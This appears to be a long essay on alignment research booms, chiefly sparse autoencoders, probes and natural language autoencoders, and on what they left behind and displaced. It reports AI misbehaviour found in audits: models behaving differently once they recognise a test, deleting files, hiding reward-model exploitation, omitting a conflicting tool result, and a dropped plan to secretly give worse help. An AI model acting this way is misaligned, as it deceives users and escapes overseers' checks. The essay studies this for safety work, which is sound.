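All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations, but most caused misbehaviour in only 1–5% or had no effect. In the situation with the inspection, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Steering with ten random SAE features caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the steering had not simply damaged the model.

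The usually cited rise in misalignment, from 0% to about 8%, comes from the most effective steering directions on one set of situations. In a second set, about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and in a third, about financial crime, it stayed at zero. Without any steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved, but by less than its original score suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained the low rates of deception Apollo had measured.

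In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the audit as a victory for a very simple method, subtracting the difference between a pair of prompts. SAEs play a larger part in the system card's account. In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour, and one of them was an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. Researchers found it by looking for features that became more active on such tests over the course of training, the kind of discovery SAEs are supposed to be good at. The audit is good evidence for steering, but it doesn't show that ordinary vectors are better than SAE features.

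Anthropic has since included the same kind of experiment in its report on Claude Sonnet 5. By 2026, the model's activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour. The company also planned to use steering in a product. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a passage from June 2026 that lists steering vectors among the ways Claude Fable 5 would, without telling the user, give less effective help with building frontier models. Anthropic dropped this plan within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction.

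### Linear probes as lie detectors

The comparisons with SAEs improved the reputation of linear probes, but researchers had good examples of each concept in those tests. Lying is harder to detect because researchers have no examples of the lies that worry them most, those told by a very capable model that is hiding a goal it acquired in training.

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies while falsely flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at AISI and found an error in the published code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

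Kretschmar and colleagues had already found in 2025 that such detectors often did little better than guessing, especially on models trained to lie. Counting to that result, it took less than a year to judge the method. But Cooney and colleagues argue that many of the models in such tests may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without any belief about it. If so, a probe that detects no lie could be right.

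They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs are visible in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that it should use feminine endings and does so. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing and does so.

The researchers scored each detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told or pressured the underlying models to lie, the detectors that don't read the reasoning typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the older probe and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers fell to about 0.5. A new probe, trained on the model's activations after someone asks whether it lied, scored 0.65. Another language model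 that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning reveals their lies.

Some researchers conclude that no current detector is reliable enough to justify confident claims about what a model believes, although a weak detector may still be useful alongside other tools. A probe can be the best available method for one task and nearly useless for a similar-sounding one, so in 2025, probes' success at detecting harmful requests was little evidence that they could detect lies.

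### Whether more people meant a faster verdict

Nobody has counted the researchers who worked on each method, but some differences in size are clear. The SAE boom was much larger than the one in contrast-consistent search, and reaching a verdict on SAEs took about four months longer. RLHF had more people than either after 2022, and the evidence that it was not enough took another 30 months to appear. Small groups produced some of the most useful tests. *Did you lie?* has three authors, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* has six, and Emmons used only a table that others had published.

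There is no sign that the number of people working on a method determined how quickly it was confirmed or ruled out. But five methods are too few to show that the number had no effect, and the methods differ in other ways. Contrast-consistent search, for example, could already be tested on existing models, and its probes take far less compute to train than a good SAE.

A clear claim seems to have done more to speed up a verdict. Burns and colleagues explained why their method should work in terms precise enough for someone else to prove them wrong. A single kind of distraction, such as Alice's opinion, was enough to seriously damage the claim. SAE researchers mostly hoped that their method would be useful for something, which no single failure can refute. It is also much easier to show that a method sometimes fails than that it will work on future models, which is one reason quick verdicts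 tend to be negative.

Strong baselines help settle a method's value sooner when people pay attention to them. The original paper on contrast-consistent search already contained the comparison that Emmons used, while the early SAE papers had few such comparisons. Open code has a less obvious effect on speed. Burns and colleagues published their code, and others were extending contrast-consistent search within months. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also published their code, but the error in it went unreported for over a year. Without the code, though, outsiders might never have found out why the original figure was too high.

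The longest delays came from waiting for a test to become possible. Nobody could check whether RLHF made language models follow a wide range of instructions until the models were capable enough to follow them. The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed a model that recognised when it was being tested, and Nanda says researchers could not have done such work even a year earlier. More people working on RLHF or steering would have done little to shorten these waits unless they had also made the models more capable.

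Researchers were waiting for good SAEs for a capable open model, which the boom itself could supply. If Google DeepMind would not have built Gemma Scope without so much interest in the method, then the size of the boom did lead to an earlier verdict on SAEs, even though most of the people involved never ran a comparison.

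## Tools, datasets and trained researchers that booms left behind

People kept using several products of the SAE boom after the comparisons of early 2025, including Gemma Scope, software libraries, a website and a benchmark. Some of these work only with SAEs, but the rest help with almost any study of a model's activations, so they would still be useful if nobody trained another SAE.

### Software and trained SAEs still in use

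The first Gemma Scope, which supplied the SAEs for the main comparisons, contained hundreds of them for two sizes of Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind, 2024). In December 2025, after giving SAE research a lower priority, DeepMind's interpretability team released a much larger successor that covers every size of Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to trace how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour, so researchers still wanted SAEs, though less for detecting single concepts.

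Collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) become outdated quickly, because an SAE is of little use outside the model and layer it was trained on. DeepMind had to train a new set for Gemma 3, and will have to train another if researchers want one for a later model.

Software lasts longer. SAELens is a library for training SAEs and for downloading and analysing ones that others have trained, including Gemma Scope 2. It had 2,577 downloads a month about two months after its first release in 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page, and 16,800 a month by about April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page. A year later, DepScope's *sae-lens* page listed 18,241 a week, or roughly 79,000 a month. SAELens's developers also published 107 new versions that year. Download counts can include automated test systems and mirror sites, as PyPI Stats warns, so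 these figures don't show that the number of users grew nearly fivefold. But they make it unlikely that people stopped using SAELens after the verdict.

TransformerLens, which lets researchers record and change a model's activations while it runs, is older than the SAE boom. It briefly included code for SAEs, but Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had removed this code and sent its users to SAELens. TransformerLens remained the general tool and supported roughly two dozen model families at that point. Larson (2026) raised this to 48 architectures and 9,000 models in *TransformerLens 3.0*. DepScope's *transformer-lens* page gives 19,350 downloads a week at the end of April 2026. This figure can't simply be added to the one for SAELens, because installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, and most of those downloads may come from people who wanted SAELens.

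Neuronpedia began as a game in which people wrote explanations of single neurons. By Neuronpedia's account, players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, turned to hosting SAEs. Much of what it has added since then has nothing to do with SAEs. Posts listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* between March 2025 and October 2026 introduce tools for tracing circuits, a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads, and several newer ways of reading activations.

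The circuit tools draw attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another as a model chose its next word. They rely on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic (2025) released the software on 29 May, and about two weeks later Neuronpedia reported that its users had already made almost 5,000 graphs. The release made possible research such as *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, whose author spent several days printing out activations and annotating them by hand, then built a partly automatic method on the tracing software and Neuronpedia. Another team has adapted the graph viewer to show circuits made of ordinary neurons, which need no transcoder.

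SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, scores SAEs on practical tasks as well as on reconstruction. It helped researchers notice that the boom's newer designs did not consistently beat older ones on most of the practical tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* uses this result as evidence against working on reconstruction alone. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that SAELens had added a related benchmark with 16,000 artificial features, which lets researchers check an SAE against a known answer. This benchmark would have been more valuable in 2024, when most of the new designs appeared.

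Companies have also used SAEs directly. Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, says it used SAE probes to detect personal data for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Goodfire argues that tests on clean, well-labelled data underestimate how well SAEs work in messier settings, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### What RLHF left behind

RLHF produced datasets of human preferences and libraries for training models on them. One dataset, OpenAssistant, contains conversations that volunteers wrote and rated to train an open chatbot. McDougall and colleagues used it to train SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, but they took only the users' prompts and had Gemma write new answers, so they did not use the ratings, which were the part specific to RLHF.

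The training methods have proved more adaptable. Reinforcement learning for language models also works when the reward is based on something other than human approval, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Hugging Face's TRL, a library that many people first used for RLHF, now supports this kind of training. Some of the newest interpretability research depends on it.

### From SAEs to natural language autoencoders

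Kantamneni co-led the 2025 study that found SAE probes no better than simpler ones. In May 2026 he was the corresponding author of an Anthropic paper on a new way to read activations, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns by compressing activations and reconstructing them, but it compresses them into a few short paragraphs of English rather than a list of active dictionary items that somebody then has to interpret.

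An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average value of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

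This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early runs, some became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point, as RLHF developers commonly do with chatbots. After training on the summaries alone, the pair explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

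Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLAs' descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. NLAs also picked up signs that the model suspected it was being tested. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated the suspicion.

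The method draws less on SAEs than the shared name suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present SAEs as earlier work with the same unsupervised approach, but most of the precedents they discuss are models that describe activations in text. The closest precedent for the reconstructor turns written prompts into steering vectors. They also acknowledge that Roger and Greenblatt proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023, the year the SAE boom began. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method. Researchers could probably have come up with the idea without two years of SAE research.

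SAEs were more useful as instruments. In one case from the audit, Opus 4.6 worked out a sum as 491, received 492 from a deliberately faulty tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active before the call. The researchers also found that SAE features generally agreed with the NLA descriptions but were often broader than the descriptions' claims.

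They then compared the two methods, NLAs and SAEs, on a harder task. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about 52 supposed biases of reward models from invented documents, then learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding it. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Agents with an NLA could do so without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed a feature for one of the biases, chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases. Auditors without training data had seemed the most likely to benefit from SAEs, so this result counts against one of the better remaining arguments for them.

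The test depended partly on earlier SAE-style research. The NLA worked at a layer where previous researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained at a later layer missed the connecting idea too. When agents could search only the data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing.

Kantamneni's experience with SAEs may have influenced how his new team introduced its method. Unlike the early SAE papers, the first NLA paper included a practical task with competing tools. Other researchers soon added more tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) tested whether NLAs reveal things that a model can't or won't report when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions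 of its activations than from the text itself.

But the problem with reconstruction scores has returned. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still judge an NLA mainly by reconstruction, although this may reveal little about whether each claim in a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had themselves found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) was another criticism within six months of the method's release. Researchers seem to have learned to test new methods earlier but not yet to have learned how to score them.

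The older methods are also still useful for some tasks. Reinforcement learning on an NLA for the largest Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. That is too slow for reading every word a model produces in training, but SAEs or linear probes might be fast enough.

### Where the researchers went

At least four of the twenty people who wrote the NLA paper (Ameisen, Batson, Lindsey and Pearce) had earlier helped scale SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. Fraser-Taliente invented the original NLA method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports people entering the field. Two other fellows built the circuit-tracing software.

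Kantamneni's publications begin with nuclear physics in 2023 and continue with how language models do physics and addition, then SAE probes and scalable oversight (ML Anthology, *Kantamneni, Subhash*). The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues began as a two-week project for newcomers Nanda was mentoring at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Here, training newcomers in a fashionable method produced some of the best evidence against it. Rajamanoharan, who designed several SAE variants, also worked on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers (ML Anthology, *Rajamanoharan, Senthooran*), which matters for monitoring.

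These careers show that people could carry interpretability skills into auditing and monitoring, but not how many did. All of these researchers co-wrote well-known papers, and someone who spent 2024 on a minor SAE variant and then left the field would be much harder to find. The changes of priority at Anthropic and DeepMind are broader evidence, because they moved whole teams towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

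A survey of a training programme's alumni would help measure this, but it would need to record what they worked on during the programme, what they do now and which skills they still use, as well as the share who stayed in alignment. Even then, if the programme selects keen and able people, many of them will probably stay in the field whatever method they start with.

### How much credit the boom deserves

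It would be a mistake to count everything that came out of a boom and is still in use as a benefit of its size. A lasting output should count only if people use it for something they would want even without the method, and only to the extent that a smaller boom would have supplied it later or not at all. Downloads of SAELens by people training yet another SAE fail the first condition unless those SAEs are useful for something. For outputs that pass it,

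credit to the boom's size = value of a year's use × years by which the larger boom brought the output forward

A tool that saves 300 researchers a week each per year would save about six researcher-years annually. If a smaller boom would have produced the same tool one year later, the larger boom gets credit for only six researcher-years, however long people use the tool. If the larger boom took an extra 100 researcher-years, it would need about 17 such tools to make up the difference. If a tool would otherwise never have existed, the boom gets credit for all the time it saves, which is about 60 researcher-years over ten years of use.

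The tools had few main builders, which suggests that an SAE boom a third the size could have left most of them. The last column of the table is a judgement based on who built each tool and why.

| Output | Main builders | Use without SAEs or transcoders | From a boom a third the size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Maintainers and outside contributors | Most research on activations | Yes, it already existed |
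| SAELens | Two maintainers, with contributors | Little | Probably, with fewer features |
| Neuronpedia | One main contributor | Neurons, attention heads, NLAs | Probably |
| Circuit-tracing software | Two fellows, with mentors | Some, mainly the graph viewer | Probably, perhaps later |
| SAEBench | Karvonen and colleagues | Little | Perhaps, in a simpler form |
| Gemma Scope and its successor | A team at Google DeepMind | Little | Perhaps not on this scale |

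SAELens' *SAE Lens* page lists its two maintainers, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Johnny Lin as the site's primary contributor. A field with a third as many SAE researchers could still have had these people working on SAELens and Neuronpedia, but they might have had less reason to do so, since Neuronpedia turned to SAEs because researchers wanted to share them.

Gemma Scope is the hardest case because it needed a company willing to pay for a lot of computing. McDougall and colleagues say they built the second collection because of the surge in SAE research, so a smaller surge might have justified a smaller collection or none. If the first collection had come later, researchers might also have taken longer to reach a verdict on SAEs, although fewer people would have been working on them in the meantime.

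Most of these tools still have their users, but if researchers abandoned SAEs, some tools would remain much more useful than others. Neuronpedia has already stayed in use through two changes of method. TransformerLens would lose some downloads but still serve most of its purpose. SAELens and Gemma Scope would be of only historical interest, except as baselines for later methods. Some of the boom's general tools are easy to overlook because they were by-products. In an update written while SAEs were its main project, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described software for saving and changing activations, which it said was "not specific to the SAE project".

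General tools last partly because other people keep repairing them. Larson, who took over TransformerLens in February 2026, had spent a decade in enterprise software. Much of the tool's present value comes from his work and that of earlier maintainers, not from the SAE boom.

Researchers could have learned many of the same skills without the SAE boom. Someone who spent 2024 on probes or steering vectors would also have learned to record activations, intervene on them and check whether a result survives a good baseline. SAE research added experience with training large dictionaries and showed that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee useful features. The boom therefore probably added only modestly to the training of people already in alignment, and that gain has to be weighed against what else they might have worked on. The gain is largest for people who entered the field only because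 SAEs excited them.

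## Research that was set aside during the booms

The people who trained SAEs in 2024 could have done other work, and the boom meant losing the value of that work. Nobody has measured this loss for any alignment method, but rough counts of who worked on what give some idea of how large it could have been.

### How many people worked on what

The counts come from three annual reviews of technical AI safety, whose compilers list the active research agendas and guess how many people work on each full time. The first review appeared in late 2023, as the SAE boom was starting. The second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, gave SAEs their own entry. The third is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). On its companion website, *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) covers the approach that DeepMind's team adopted after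 SAEs, which applies simple tools such as probes and steering to specific safety problems.

| Review | Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RLHF and similar training methods | about 1,000 |
| 2023 | Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | about 80 |
| 2023 | Steering and related work on activations | 15–20 |
| 2023 | Sixteen theoretical agendas, added together | about 70 |
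| 2024 | RLHF and similar training methods | over 1,000 |
| 2024 | Mechanistic interpretability in general | over 100 |
| 2024 | SAEs | 10–50 |
| 2025 | RLHF and similar training methods | over 500 |
| 2025 | Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |

These figures are very rough. For the two later reviews, the compilers used only public information, did not specialise in most of the topics, and spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. The 2023 review also drew on private correspondence, but its compilers expected it to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. Many entries overlap, and the categories change from year to year, so the lower figure for RLHF in 2025 doesn't mean that half the people left. The list for pragmatic interpretability includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who presumably don't count towards the 30–60. One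 organisation complained that the 2025 review linked correctly to three of its outputs but gave them titles that a language model seemed to have invented.

People sometimes repeat a higher figure for SAEs. In early 2025, a self-described outsider wrote that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs. This was only his impression, and it fits the 2024 estimates only if SAE research was at the top of its estimated range and the wider field was near the bottom of its own.

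### From researcher-years to displaced work

A boom displaces less work than it uses, because some of the people who join would not otherwise have worked on alignment:

displaced work = researcher-years in the boom × share that would otherwise have gone to other alignment work

If a boom uses 100 researcher-years and 20% of that time would otherwise have gone to other alignment work, the boom displaces 20 researcher-years of that work and adds 80 to the field. If the share is 80%, it adds only 20.

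In the 16 months before the verdict, 10–50 people working on SAEs would have put in 13–67 researcher-years. If 20–80% of that work displaced other research, the displaced research comes to 3–53 researcher-years. Even the highest figure is only about nine months' work for the people on the 16 theoretical agendas.

RLHF may have displaced more research, because so many people work on it. Most of them work for companies that would have wanted helpful chatbots anyway, so few of them would otherwise have done other alignment research. But if 1,000 people work on RLHF and only 5% of them would have done other alignment research, that is still 50 researcher-years displaced every year.

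The loss from a boom also depends on how much the displaced work would have been worth. The estimate should use the marginal alternative, which is the work these people would actually have moved to, rather than the best project anyone can name. Suppose a year spent on the boom's method is worth 1 unit, and the boom used 100 researcher-years and displaced 80. If a neglected project was worth 3 units a year, valuing all 80 displaced years at that rate would imply that the boom gave up 240 units to gain 100. But perhaps that project had room for only five more researcher-years, and everything else on offer was worth 0.8 units a year. The displaced work would then have been worth at most 5 × 3 + 75 × 0.8 = 75 units. If nobody would have joined the neglected project anyway, the loss was 80 × 0.8 = 64 units.

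Most of the value lost during a boom probably comes from experienced researchers setting aside other alignment work. Suppose they supplied 20 of the 100 researcher-years and would have spent 90% of that time on other alignment work worth 3 units a year. Newcomers supplied the other 80, but would have spent only 10% of that time on other alignment work, worth 1 unit a year. The boom then displaced 54 units of work by experienced researchers and 8 by newcomers. In this example, most of the loss is in what a few established people stopped doing, even though newcomers are far more numerous.

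SAEs seem to have mostly displaced other interpretability research. About 80 people were already working on ambitious mechanistic interpretability in late 2023, so many of those who took up SAEs probably came from nearby projects. When DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority, Smith and colleagues planned to compare models before and after further training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length. Anthropic's team also stayed in interpretability when its priorities changed. These choices are imperfect evidence of what experienced SAE researchers would otherwise have done in 2023, because some of the models they wanted to study did not exist then.

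### Simple baselines

In October 2023, the month of Anthropic's first SAE paper, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published a very simple way to find a direction for truth in a model's activations. Their method was difference in means, here the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

To judge a new statement, a researcher multiplies its activations by θ, number by number, and adds up the results. A higher total means the statement looks more like the true ones. The method needs labelled examples, but no training beyond calculating two averages. Marks and Tegmark found that these class-mean directions worked on new kinds of statement at least as well as more elaborate probes. Shifting activations along the class-mean directions was also more effective at making a model treat false statements as true, which suggests the model was using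 something close to them.

Truthfulness researchers knew this result, but few SAE papers in the following year used difference in means as a baseline. Marks himself is on the 2024 review's list of SAE researchers. AxBench compared SAEs with difference in means on a large scale in January 2025, 15 months after both were available, and difference in means did better at both detection and steering.

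In 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind were surprised by how well linear probes did in absolute terms on a task as complex as recognising harmful intent. They concluded that developers could already use probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. Their surprise is further evidence that researchers had neglected simple methods, because a leading interpretability team would not have been surprised if the field had been testing probes on such tasks throughout 2024.

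Others have since used probes this way. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in AI agents, and probes that detect it quickly enough to monitor the agents as they work. Researchers could not have built quite the same monitor in 2024, when agents were much weaker, but they could have learned more about when probes work and when they fail.

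Failing to use baselines is the best-evidenced kind of neglect. Baselines already existed, took little effort to try and used the same skills, so we don't have to guess whether researchers would have changed fields. Later comparisons also showed that the results mattered. The 2024 staff estimate implies 5–25 researcher-years of SAE work every six months. If better use of baselines had brought the verdict on SAEs forward by six months, that much work would have come after the verdict. Not everyone would have stopped, and some of that work was useful anyway. But even if the comparison had taken two researcher-years and only a third of the people had changed course, it would probably have freed more researcher time than it used, unless SAE staffing was near the bottom of the range.

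### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret, and in 2023 they had good evidence for this. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not think of any explanation. An OpenAI project he started the same year found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

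Two November 2026 posts on Anthropic's alignment blog, both from the company's fellowship programme, also return to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by how active it is, so it works like a small steering vector that the context switches on.

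One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", but an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to test three common objections to studying neurons:

- A neuron mixes unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
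- Neurons in different layers use different codes. When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- A single fact is spread over many neurons. This was usually true, since they had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first finding is limited in scope. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so a single example is not enough to summarise it.

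Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search picked promising neurons based on the texts that activate them, their descriptions and what they add to the output. This required no training or labels, and the neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

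Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire reached similar conclusions two weeks earlier in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could tell a text that activates the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy.

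Larger models may still be hard to read this way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needed about 286,000. The 92.2% figure also left out a group of neurons that the Qwen model uses on every token. With those included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. For an older image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave worse explanations than the main directions along which the activations vary.

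Neurons are a serious rival to SAEs, but it is less clear that the boom held back research on them, since that work continued throughout. In October 2024, Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. By automatic measures, these were about as good as a human expert's. In November 2025, the same research group, Transluce, showed that researchers could trace a model's computations through neurons about as concisely and accurately as through SAE features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used a layer's combined output as the baseline instead of the neurons' activations, which was another weak baseline that favoured SAEs.

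The model in the "John" example was available in 2024, so someone could have done part of the recent work about two years sooner. Other parts needed AI agents that could examine thousands of neurons, which were not available then. The neglect of neurons therefore probably delayed one promising approach by less than two years. That delay could be a large loss if neurons become the standard unit of analysis, but a small one if they prove useful only for some tasks.

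### Agendas far from interpretability

Some critics think interpretability as a whole drew too many people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made this argument in August 2023, shortly before the SAE boom. He reviewed the many ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk and argued that most were weak, or that other research could achieve the same goals better. He did not expect interpretability to detect deception in advanced models any time soon, and he thought conceptual work on alignment was more urgent.

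The 2023 review gives this argument some support. It estimated that more people worked on ambitious mechanistic interpretability than on all 16 theoretical agendas combined, most of which had fewer than five people. Its compilers also thought, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably had enough people by then. Some problems still attract little work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values but only six that could help with corrigibility, keeping an AI system willing to accept correction or shutdown. These counts are generous, since the 2024 review listed SAEs among the approaches that could help with specifying values.

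Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 that neural networks, like other complex systems, are too complicated to explain by taking them apart piece by piece, and that researchers could have foreseen the disappointment with SAEs. He would put more effort into representation engineering, which starts from high-level concepts such as honesty and finds the pattern of activations that goes with each. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge. Representation engineering is also similar to using linear probes and steering vectors, so SAE researchers could have taken it up within weeks.

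Hendrycks's argument about displacement is stronger than Segerie's, because far more people would have moved to the alternative he favors than to Segerie's. Defenders of interpretability reply to Segerie that research effort isn't interchangeable. Interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and people with a machine-learning background can start on it easily. Many of them would find theoretical alignment research discouraging, because they could work for months without knowing whether they had made progress. Some would have taken ordinary machine-learning jobs instead, for which interpretability is good training. If so, moving them out of interpretability would not have produced more theory.

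Critics can answer that this is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The two positions are compatible, and some researchers hold both. Interpretability may attract people because they can make progress on it, while the field still needs more people on problems where progress is hard. If so, the criticism applies mainly to the few researchers who could do good work on either. How much the field lost depends on how many of them chose interpretability, which can't be determined from the reviews.

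The reply that researchers aren't interchangeable also doesn't apply to money. An SAE researcher might have been unable to switch to theory, but a funder could have given the same grant to a theorist. When money is scarce, the alternative to a grant is the best application the funder turned down, which may have nothing to do with interpretability. Segerie's argument is therefore stronger as advice to funders than as advice to researchers. Testing it would require comparing the grants funders made with the applications they rejected in the same rounds, but funders rarely publish the rejected applications.

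The boom may also have made the field larger. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that after early successes with methods like SAEs, tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability. Some of this money might otherwise have gone to other alignment work, but donors and companies might not have spent the rest on alignment at all. Similarly, some newcomers might otherwise have worked on other alignment problems, while others might not have entered the field. Researchers could survey them about whether they would have worked on alignment without SAEs, although the answers would be unreliable several years later.

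At least one other large agenda grew during the SAE boom, which is evidence that SAEs did not draw much effort away from the rest of the field. The 2023 review counted about 63 people working on evaluations of what AI models can do, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put evaluation work at over 100 people. The 2024 review also reported a continuing shift towards AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

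By the end of 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main centres of alignment theory, had turned to policy rather than interpretability. That year, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made AI governance its top recommendation, replacing technical safety research, which had held that place for four years. Policy work may therefore have drawn more people away from theory than SAEs did.

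## Bursts in mainstream machine learning as comparison cases

Researchers in mainstream machine learning have rushed into new methods many times. For several of these bursts, someone later reran the competing methods under equal conditions, which shows how much of the reported progress remains in a fair comparison. Most of the bursts are also old enough that we can see what became of the methods.

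### Four bursts that shrank under fair comparison

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. After Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, other researchers proposed many variants, often by changing the loss, the formula that training tries to minimise. More than three years into this burst, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven losses in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, two from the original paper and five later ones. They used nearly the same network for all seven and tried 100 combinations of settings for each loss on each of four image collections. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics chip.

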